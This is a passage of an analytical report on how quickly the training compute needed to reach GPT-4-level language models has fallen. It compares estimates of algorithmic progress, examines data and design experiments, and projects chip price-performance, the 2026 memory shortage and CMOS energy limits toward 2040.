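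*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* partly deals with the problem by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. The regression relates 809 models' MMLU-Pro scores to their training compute, release period and developer. Microsoft's models used compute 60× as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3× as efficiently. After accounting for these differences, the progress shared by all developers was 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.4× a year.

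The regression doesn't fully answer Whitfill. It treats a developer's advantage as constant, although developers can improve at different speeds. Efficiency also differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developer. But the regression does make a rate of around 3× a year more believable for progress shared across the industry.

### Rohin Shah's objections to the 60× estimate

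Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that Scher's results came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong, but he still thought the change in the average was large for two models and preferred the median.

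Shah also argues that catching up with a model that wasted compute is much easier than catching up with an efficient one, and he would report the two rates separately instead of averaging them. This report always starts from GPT-4, so the series at 20 matters more here than an average that includes attempts to match Grok 3.

Shah also saw the spread of the results as a sign that the method was unreliable. Across versions of the analysis, individual levels gave rates from 1.15× a year to more than 10^16×. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number. His overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, and he pointed out that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× he had previously believed. Shah also thought 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and their predictions for the following year differed by less than a factor of two.

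The remaining disagreement was about how much test scores exaggerate progress. Developers increasingly train models to do well on well-known tests, and test questions sometimes leak into the training text. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing tests whose results major developers publish with other tests. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At their average value of k, 0.12 units is equivalent to about twice the compute. That would explain only a small part of a 150-fold fall, although a small model designed to score well on an index could benefit more than the average model.

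Reasoning models raise a different problem because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which uses more compute per question. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba that came out seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about one-eleventh as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B and performed better. But it produced about 60 million tokens during the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimated that it cost $38 to run, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

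Scher counts reasoning training as a software improvement and argues that answering usually takes little compute. Shah thinks the compute used to answer matters for the tasks on which people currently rely on AI. Both positions are reasonable, but this report considers only training compute. A developer can use reasoning to match GPT-4's ability with less of it. This is harder if the model must also run on as little compute as GPT-4, and the 8.6× rate doesn't apply in that case.

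### Compute that the estimates leave out

These records mostly cover pretraining compute, so growth in post-training makes newer models seem to have used less compute than they did. Scher believes post-training was less than 10% of pretraining for most of the models he used. If he is wrong and a recent model used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, its true total is twice the recorded figure. Correcting for this would cut the 2.2-OOM fall at GPT-4's level by 0.3 OOM and reduce the yearly rate from 8.6× to about 6.4×.

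Very little evidence exists on how quickly post-training improves. Epoch AI lists an informal estimate of 3× a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Epoch AI also lists a one-time gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

Distillation leaves more compute uncounted, because the records omit both training the larger model and generating its answers. This may partly explain Microsoft's 60-fold advantage, since its Phi models rely heavily on synthetic text written by other models.

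Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they expected distillation to affect their results. Including those models lowered the estimate from 6× to 5×. This isn't strong evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose it and some of the supposedly undistilled models may also have learned from other models.

Leaving the larger model's compute out of the cost of reaching GPT-4 level is mostly justified, because a newcomer pays for access to that model's answers but not for its training. The calculation would change if the owners of stronger models stopped others from using them this way.

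### Why 3× and 20× can both be right

The estimates are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | What the rate describes | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× at first, later 1.5–64× |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce"…* | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | 3.4× | |
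| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Test scores of the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Cheapest model in each band, median | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at GPT-4's index score | 8.6× | 7.8–33× with one model removed |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each level, median | 16× | |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each level, weighted average | 57× | |

A rate near 3× a year reasonably describes the average improvement in the whole field's pretraining methods over a decade. A rate near 20× can also be right, because it measures how quickly the minimum training compute needed for a given test score fell after 2023. That rate includes gains from post-training, reasoning and distillation, and it follows the most efficient developer at every step. If post-training multiplies the 3× from pretraining by another 3× a year, the combined rate is 9×, close to the two results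 for GPT-4's level. That agreement may be a coincidence, because the evidence for the post-training figure is weak and the two gains may overlap.

The compute needed to run a model provides another check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After adjustment for better hardware, the fall in price implies an efficiency gain of 3.2× a year. Pooling this with three estimates based on training gives 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Efficiency can improve at different rates for running and training models, but the result is still a reason to doubt rates as high as 60×. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and that this is the most uncertain input to his model.

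In February 2026, Epoch AI published Anson Ho's guess that software gains are 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That is 1 OOM a year, with a range of 0.3 to 1.7, and it includes post-training. Ho, who was lead author on both equation-based studies of language models, made this judgement from all the studies together and says it could easily change. He is somewhat reassured that different methods all suggest gains of several times a year.

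Ho also raises a difficulty with his estimate of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. At that rate, software would have become about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gain, along with a few innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. The reproductions of GPT-2 add to the difficulty because they suggest that software for a model of that size improved by less than 2× a year. A rate of 10× a year fits the fall in compute needed to match GPT-4's test scores between 2023 and 2025, but there is no record of software improving that quickly for a decade or more.

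## Testing by experiment where software gains come from

Records of published models can't show which changes reduced the compute needed for training, because developers changed their designs, data and scale all at once. Researchers can separate these causes by experiment, training some models with old methods and others with new ones, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same result. The experiments published so far are tiny compared with GPT-4's training run, but they help explain how software could improve so quickly while the design of language models changed so little.

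### Small gains from most design changes

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reversed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the differences were small. The current way of encoding the order of tokens made training 44% more efficient than the original Transformer's method. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit in the network applies to its input, added 17%. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of parameter adjustments at each stage of training, made less than 5% difference. The two largest gains, both below 2×, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range and from using a better rule for adjusting the parameters.

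These gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes together and measured a combined gain of only 1.33×, while the separate results implied about 3.5×. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7×, which is still lower than implied. The researchers suggest that an old component does worse in a modern model than in the design it was built for, so testing components one at a time exaggerates each one's contribution. They also found that papers proposing an improvement tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do.

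### Gains that grow with compute

The gain from switching to the Transformer, however, grew with training compute in these experiments. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed memory of what came before. A Transformer can refer back to each earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds on the same web text, using Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and would have needed 26 times as much to match one trained with 3×10^16 FLOP.

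The advantage grows because the two scaling curves have different slopes. On logarithmic axes, the scaling law for loss above the unavoidable minimum is a straight line, and the size of its exponent, a, determines how steeply the line falls. If two designs have the same a, their lines are parallel and the better design saves the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured an a of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the lines move apart. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives:

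gain = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, C, multiplies its advantage by about 2.4 even if nobody improves the Transformer, so the gain is scale-dependent. By contrast, a Transformer with the four older components had an a of 0.089, which makes its scaling curve almost parallel to the modern version's. Those four improvements therefore reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale tested.

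Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a simpler example. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, does very little for small models but became important as models grew. Layer normalisation helped even the much smaller networks of 2016 and still helps today.

A scale-dependent gain can also come from correcting a mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a scaling law that implied developers should use most of any extra compute to train bigger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training text as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that parameters and training text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the later law was right and calculated how much compute the earlier advice would waste. By their formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by about 1.2× at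 10^20 FLOP, 9× at 2×10^23 and 60× at GPT-4's 2×10^25.

They then added up the gains at 2×10^23 FLOP, which they took as the typical size of a notable training run in 2025:

| Change since the LSTM | Gain | OOMs | Grows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 846× | 2.9 | Yes |
| Chinchilla correction | Nearly 10× | 1.0 | Yes |
| Everything else | About 2.5× | 0.4 | Assumed not to |
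| Total | 21,400× | 4.3 | |

Two changes therefore account for 91% of the total in OOMs. "Everything else" includes a gain of 2× for mixtures of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies and treated as constant. The gain may not be constant. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two later studies in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* in which it grows with compute. The two studies disagree on its size, with one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

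### A long extrapolation from small models

The largest models in these experiments took at most about 10^18 FLOP to train, and the LSTMs less than 10^17. Extending the lines to 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating by at least five OOMs, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls heroic. GPT-4's training run was two OOMs larger than that.

Small errors in slope produce very large errors in the estimated gain over that distance. In a revised version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360× at the compute typical of 2023, about half their original 6,930×. When they made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

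The comparison may also put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. In the experiments, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, which is slightly more than the whole gap between the two designs at 10^15 FLOP. A better setting that nobody has found yet could narrow the gap or change how it varies with compute.

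The widening gap is easier to trust than the 21,400× total because it appears within the tested range. The revised experiments, which included larger LSTMs, also found a clear difference in slope. The total is only a rough estimate, and it leaves out changes in data because all the models were trained on the same text.

### How much comes from data

AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which has almost the same design but performs far worse. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, since training on more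 text also takes more compute. Millidge also notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he can tell, from large AI developers. These revenues show how much developers value better data, but they don't measure how much compute it saves.

Millidge admits that he has little detailed evidence and suggests training old and new designs on old and new datasets, with compute held fixed. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published results from a very similar experiment. The gains of 12× from data and 3.7× from model design mentioned in connection with GPT-2 come from those results.

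Patel and Han chose one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from a collection of web pages linked from Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from a far larger web crawl. Patel and Han trained a model with each of the 49 combinations at about 3×10^18 FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. To measure the gains, they also trained models with the recipes and datasets at 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, choosing the best balance of parameters and text each time. The 3.7× gain from model design therefore excludes the Chinchilla correction. It also excludes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer.

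Data gains depend on what the tests measure. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that added scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions to web text, did worse than models trained on the older Reddit collection, probably because the tests were in ordinary English, where training on code or legal opinions helps little. Millidge makes a similar point about Llama 2, which could probably answer more questions than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody tests models on such questions.

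Patel and Han warn that their data gains may not carry over to large models. A small model can store only a limited amount, so it benefits from strictly filtered text, but a large one may learn from nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which developers then have to repeat many times. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selection can't keep producing gains forever. But the experiment didn't test synthetic data or material written by paid experts, so it may have missed some of the most important recent improvements.

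Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested the concern about size directly in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. Training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute, but the best results when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes through the text. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, presumably because they could still learn which words tend to appear together.

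The benefit of filtering therefore shrinks as compute grows, while the Transformer's increases. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to an archive of 240 trillion. They predict that using the whole archive could start to beat a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times GPT-4's training compute. This is another long extrapolation, and the benefit of filtering probably declines well before that point. But the result gives no reason to expect filtering to stop helping in runs of GPT-4's size or smaller.

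Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study of training datasets in larger runs, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. It claims a 10× gain for its own filtered dataset, close to Patel and Han's 12×, although most common web datasets were within 3× of each other. Better data probably accounts for about one OOM of the software gain available to a developer who started with 2019 datasets. It is harder to say how much is left for a developer who starts with GPT-4's data, because OpenAI hasn't described that dataset.

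### What a fixed capability gains

If software gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on whether compute is growing. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only make their models bigger. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, an analyst who compares each year's models with an LSTM will find a further 10× of progress, or about 1.4× a year, even though nobody has improved the software since 2018.

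Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate the size of this effect. Between 2017 and 2025, the software gain was 21,400× along the path of rising compute, or a doubling about every 7 months. For a developer whose budget stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was only 155×, or a doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the initial switch to the Transformer.

GPT-4 level is a fixed point on the old curve, so a new method cuts the original 2×10^25 FLOP by a single factor, which doesn't grow when other developers start training larger models. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't further reduce the compute needed to reach its level. OpenAI finished GPT-4 after the Chinchilla result appeared, and the Chinchilla correction can reduce that compute only if OpenAI hadn't already made it. The two changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues'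 total therefore contribute little or nothing to a projection that starts from GPT-4.

Future scale-dependent methods will help, but each may save less compute at GPT-4 level than at the frontier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new design gives no gain at 10^20 FLOP and that the gain rises as C^0.1 above that, where C is training compute. The design cuts compute by a factor of 5.4 in a frontier run of 2×10^27 FLOP and by 3.4 at GPT-4's original 2×10^25. If better data has already cut the compute for GPT-4 level to 2×10^23 FLOP, the factor is only 2.1. As the compute needed for GPT-4 level falls, later gains of this type get smaller, although data filtering becomes more valuable.

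Rates based on the whole field's rising compute, such as the 2.7× a year from pretraining loss, could therefore be too high for GPT-4-level AI. This effect can't have inflated the fast catch-up rates, such as the 8.6× a year at GPT-4's score, because compute was shrinking in those series, which would have reduced any scale-dependent advantage over older methods.

When Patel and Han changed design and data together, the gain was 1.57× a year. That is only 2.9× over 28 months, which leaves a factor of about 50 unexplained in the 150-fold fall at GPT-4's score over 28 months. Early reasoning models, for which Epoch AI lists a gain of roughly 10×, could account for much of that. The remaining factor of 5 could easily come from distillation, synthetic data and training aimed at the tests. Nobody has measured this breakdown for GPT-4-level models, and the 2.9× comes from models trained with a millionth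 of GPT-4's compute.

The breakdown would also explain why GPT-2-level software improved so much more slowly. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so a model has to solve some problems before the training can improve it. Forethought notes that the method seems to work poorly or not at all on models below a certain size. Unlike models near GPT-4 level, a model like GPT-2 probably can't benefit from it.

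Developers can refine reasoning training, but they can gain the 10× from adopting it only once. Distillation may keep improving as larger models provide better answers to learn from, so growth in frontier compute can still indirectly reduce the compute needed to train a GPT-4-level model. The experiments make it harder to justify extending the rate of 8.6× a year to 2040, because the gains that researchers have reproduced by changing public designs and data are much smaller. They don't show that the rate was wrong for 2023 to 2025.

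### Correcting a laboratory's own estimate

AI developers can measure software gains better than outsiders because they have both their old methods and their new ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, guesses how developers make these measurements and suggests a correction. He examines whether automated AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed supply of chips, but the correction is also useful here. All the numbers in the example are invented for illustration.

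A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3×10^25. From the 2025 scaling curve, it estimates that the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10^26 by 3×10^25 gives a software gain of about 3.3×. Part of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger.

To remove that part, the company trains another model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. This model is weaker, and the old methods would need only 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match it, so the corrected gain is 2.5×. If the uncorrected figure were too high by the same factor every year, using it would add about 2.1 OOMs to a 17-year projection.

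Davidson expects the real correction to be modest because companies probably compare their methods every few months. By the next comparison, the last period's innovations are part of both the old curve and the new one, so their growing advantage over much older methods no longer counts as new progress. The bias is much greater when analysts compare every model with methods from 2012 or 2017.

For the capability question, the company should always retrain at 2×10^25 FLOP, the size of GPT-4's run. For the cost question, it should keep reducing the new run's compute until the model only just matches GPT-4, then divide 2×10^25 FLOP by the compute used in that final run. A company that reports only the gain at its largest scale, currently well above GPT-4's, answers neither question. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the data needed for this kind of correction.

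## Projecting hardware gains to 2040

Hardware gains, the growth in FLOP per dollar, are easier to measure than software gains because chips have published speeds and mostly known prices. Performance per dollar has grown about 1.3× a year over the long run, but about 1.5× a year since 2023. To project it to 2040, we have to choose between these rates and check whether either can continue that long within physical limits.

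### Performance per dollar since 2023

The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is that computing performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOM a year. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data covers 24 kinds of chip, but most of the spending was on Nvidia's. A line fitted through the twelve quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025 gives a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66× a year.

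That interval is probably too narrow, because twelve quarters cover barely two generations of chips. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were mostly choosing Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to the next generation, Blackwell. The estimated growth rate also depends on how it is calculated. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise, or 1.40× a year instead of 1.49×.

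Epoch AI measures performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same, so the trend leaves out most of the gain from lower precision. The trend also does not account for utilisation, because it uses peak speeds.

Longer records show slower growth. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s (1.32× a year). Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling every 2.46 years for GPUs in general (1.33× a year) and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning (1.40× a year). The common assumption of 1.3× a year is a reasonable long-run average, and growth over the past three years has been unusually fast.

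### What buyers and renters pay

The purchase prices in Epoch AI's trend include Nvidia's profit margin on its chips. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for them Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar at the end of 2025 as Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. Nvidia's margin accounts for part of the difference.

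Competition could reduce these margins. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025 and that the components cost about $52 billion. If prices fell to the cost of components, a dollar would buy 3.8 times as much, a one-time gain of 0.6 OOM. Prices can't fall quite that far, because chip designers also have to pay for research and testing.

Most developers who train a single model would rent chips instead of buying them. An H100 bought for $30,000 and used for five years costs 68 cents an hour. Renting one costs far more because the price also has to cover servers, networking, buildings, staff and profit, and it depends on how scarce chips are. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By mid-October 2026, it had reached $2.74 for completed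 transactions and $3.53 for advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips became available.

At 40% utilisation, a GPT-4-sized run takes about 14 million H100-hours. Its rental cost therefore rose from about $24 million to $38 million in a year, although the two prices come from different indices and may not be fully comparable. SemiAnalysis also found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, so those customers had seen no hardware gain over that time.

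### The memory shortage of 2026

Much of the pressure on prices comes from memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The servers around them also need DRAM, as well as NAND flash for storage. According to the Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold.

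TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates DRAM and NAND's share of the large cloud companies' capital spending at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. SemiAnalysis adds that server makers raised prices by much more than their costs had risen, leading some operators to delay or abandon new data centres, which made chips even harder to rent.

Epoch AI's component data allows a rough estimate of how much this could raise chip prices. HBM made up 63% of component costs at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. Since components cost about a quarter of what buyers pay, HBM accounts for about a sixth of the price. If HBM rose 4.5-fold, as DRAM has, and chip designers passed on only the extra cost, chips would cost nearly 60% more. That would be a loss of 0.2 OOM, or less than two years of progress at 1.3× a year.

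Forecasters expect memory prices to keep rising for now, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast rise of 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, slowing to 0–5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026) reports that memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity to long-term deals. These deals last three to five years, so prices could stay high until around 2030. Manufacturers would still have a decade to build more plants before 2040. The shortage is a better reason to doubt the recent trend of 1.49× a year, because that trend ends in December 2025, before the worst of the price rises.

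### Where past gains came from

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), slides from a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, breaks down a 1,000-fold rise in the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip over ten years. A later version, published by the National Academies, extends this to 5,000-fold over twelve years. Both figures are for running models, not training them, and neither accounts for price.

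| Source of the gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 | Room for more before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | Little below 4 bits |
| Complex instructions (matrix units) | 12.5× | 12.5× | Up to about 10×, hard to get |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× | About 1.6× from a tighter pitch |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | Already counted |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2× | Raises cost as well |
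| Total | 1,000× | About 5,000× | |

Shorter number formats gave the largest gain. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about 16 times smaller. The latest chips support 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go shorter. A developer who starts from GPT-4 can still benefit, because the A100 had no 8-bit floating-point mode, so OpenAI must have trained with longer numbers. Each halving of the length roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so moving from 16 bits to 4 could give up to 4×, or 0.6 OOM. The real gain may be much smaller, as in nanochat, where 8-bit arithmetic saved only 4%.

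Complex instructions reduce overhead. A chip uses energy and circuitry to fetch and decode each instruction, so issuing one for every multiplication is wasteful. A matrix unit performs a whole block of multiplications and additions with a single instruction. Nvidia introduced these units in 2017 with the V100, whose peak speed in Dally's chart is about six times that of its predecessor, the P100. Introducing matrix units was a one-time gain that helps explain why Epoch AI finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, an improvement of about 1.5× a year over nine years.

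Further specialisation can reduce the remaining overhead. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. They assume that at least a third of these, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare multiplier might need only 4,800, so a more specialised chip could in principle do up to ten times as much with the same number of transistors. However, much of the other circuitry controls the multipliers and supplies them with data, and a chip without it would be useful for fewer kinds of model.

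Smaller transistors contributed only 2.5× to 3× in Dally's breakdown, and the next gains look smaller. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, projects that the distance between neighbouring transistor gates will fall from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If both dimensions shrink by that proportion, 1.6 times as many transistors will fit in the same area. Chipmakers and imec, a Belgian research centre, are also developing transistors stacked on top of one another, which would raise density without placing gates closer together. Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, moves to a 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* projects that capacity on such advanced processes will become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, so buyers may not see the full benefit in lower prices.

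The breakdown omits memory and networking because they affect how much of a chip's peak speed a training run can use, not the peak speed itself. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations, so a chip has to reuse each number many times. Faster memory and links raise utilisation, which can increase FLOP per dollar by at most a factor of 2.5.

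The cost of memory could also hold back progress. If every other component became free but the memory needed for each unit of computing stayed at its end-of-2025 price, total component costs would fall by a factor of only 1.6. Performance per dollar can keep growing for long only if memory becomes cheaper or chips need less of it.

The gains engineers can already foresee would roughly support the long-run trend. A 1.6-fold increase in density, a tenfold reduction in overhead and a 3.8-fold fall in margins multiply to 61×, or 1.8 OOMs. Everything would have to go well to get that much. But the calculation leaves out stacked transistors, lower precision and ideas nobody has had yet, and a similar list made in 2012 would probably have left out most of the advances that followed.

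### The least energy a chip can use

The physical limits on energy use offer another way to judge how long the trend can last. A data centre can remove only so much heat from each chip, so chips can't keep getting faster unless they also do more operations per joule. According to Epoch AI, energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate.

The most basic limit is Landauer's principle. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into a single known state. The information has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is:

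k × T × ln 2 = 1.38×10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10^−21 joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin (300 K is about room temperature). An H100 uses about 7×10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. Real chips can't get close to that limit, so it is of little use for projecting hardware gains to 2040.

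Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a limit for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all digital chips. They considered 4-bit operations, which need the least energy, and added up the two main ways in which a chip loses energy:

energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + capacitance × wire length × wires × voltage²

The first part is the energy lost when transistors switch. A transistor operating near Landauer's limit would make constant errors because of random thermal motion, and making it reliable takes perhaps ten to a hundred times as much energy. Ho and colleagues allowed between 3×10^−20 and 10^−18 joules per switch. To count the switches, they started with a design for a 4-bit multiplier that needs about 300 transistors. If about a tenth of those switch in each operation, the minimum is 30 switches. Control circuits and other overhead could raise the count to 3,000.

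The second part is the energy lost in charging the wires between transistors. This energy depends on capacitance per metre, the charge a metre of wire holds for each volt, which has barely changed since 2007. The researchers allowed it to fall by up to a factor of ten. They let wire length range from 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. Voltage matters most because the energy depends on its square, but transistors leak too much current if it drops too low.

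With every range set to its middle value, switching and wiring each use about 5×10^−17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues repeatedly sampled from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule. This is about half the figure from the middle values, because in most draws one of the two losses is well above its middle value and makes up most of the total.

To compare this with an H100, they divided by 16, since a 16-bit multiplication should take about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9×10^14 16-bit operations per joule, compared with about 1.4×10^12 for an H100, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or 2.3 OOMs. The standard deviation is 0.7 OOM, so the possible improvement could easily be as low as 40-fold or as high as 1,000-fold.

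The 207-fold headroom applies at constant precision. If developers also switched from 16-bit to 4-bit training, and each 4-bit operation still counted as one FLOP, the headroom would be about 3,300-fold, or 3.5 OOMs. But the estimate could be too generous, because it mainly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, and moving data to and from memory takes far more energy.

At recent rates, chips would get close to the central estimate of the limit around 2040. At the 40% annual gain reported by Rahman (2024) in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, the remaining 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years, until 2039. Epoch AI's overview also gives 40% a year, but its stated doubling time of 2.7 years implies only 29%, which would put the limit about 21 years away, in 2044. Progress would probably slow well before either date, as further savings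 became harder to find.

### Ways around the limit

The estimate covers only conventional chips, and several other technologies could do better. The most important is reversible computing. Today's chips lose almost all the energy stored in a transistor or wire each time it switches. Reversible circuits would recover and reuse most of that energy, and because they don't erase information, Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy they dissipate. Designers would have to rework their circuits thoroughly, and Ho and colleagues regard reversible computing as very difficult with digital CMOS.

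Other options include analog chips, which represent numbers as continuous quantities instead of bits, and chips that do arithmetic inside the memory, so data doesn't have to travel. Optical links could carry data as light and avoid the energy needed to charge wires. Carbon nanotubes could replace some of the metal wiring. Any of these could matter by 2040, but they would have to compete on price with CMOS, which the industry has been refining for decades. There isn't enough evidence to include them in a central projection.

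### How energy affects the price of training

An energy limit sets a minimum price for computing, because electricity costs money even if the chips are free. Current prices are still far above that minimum. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with $30,000 for the chip.

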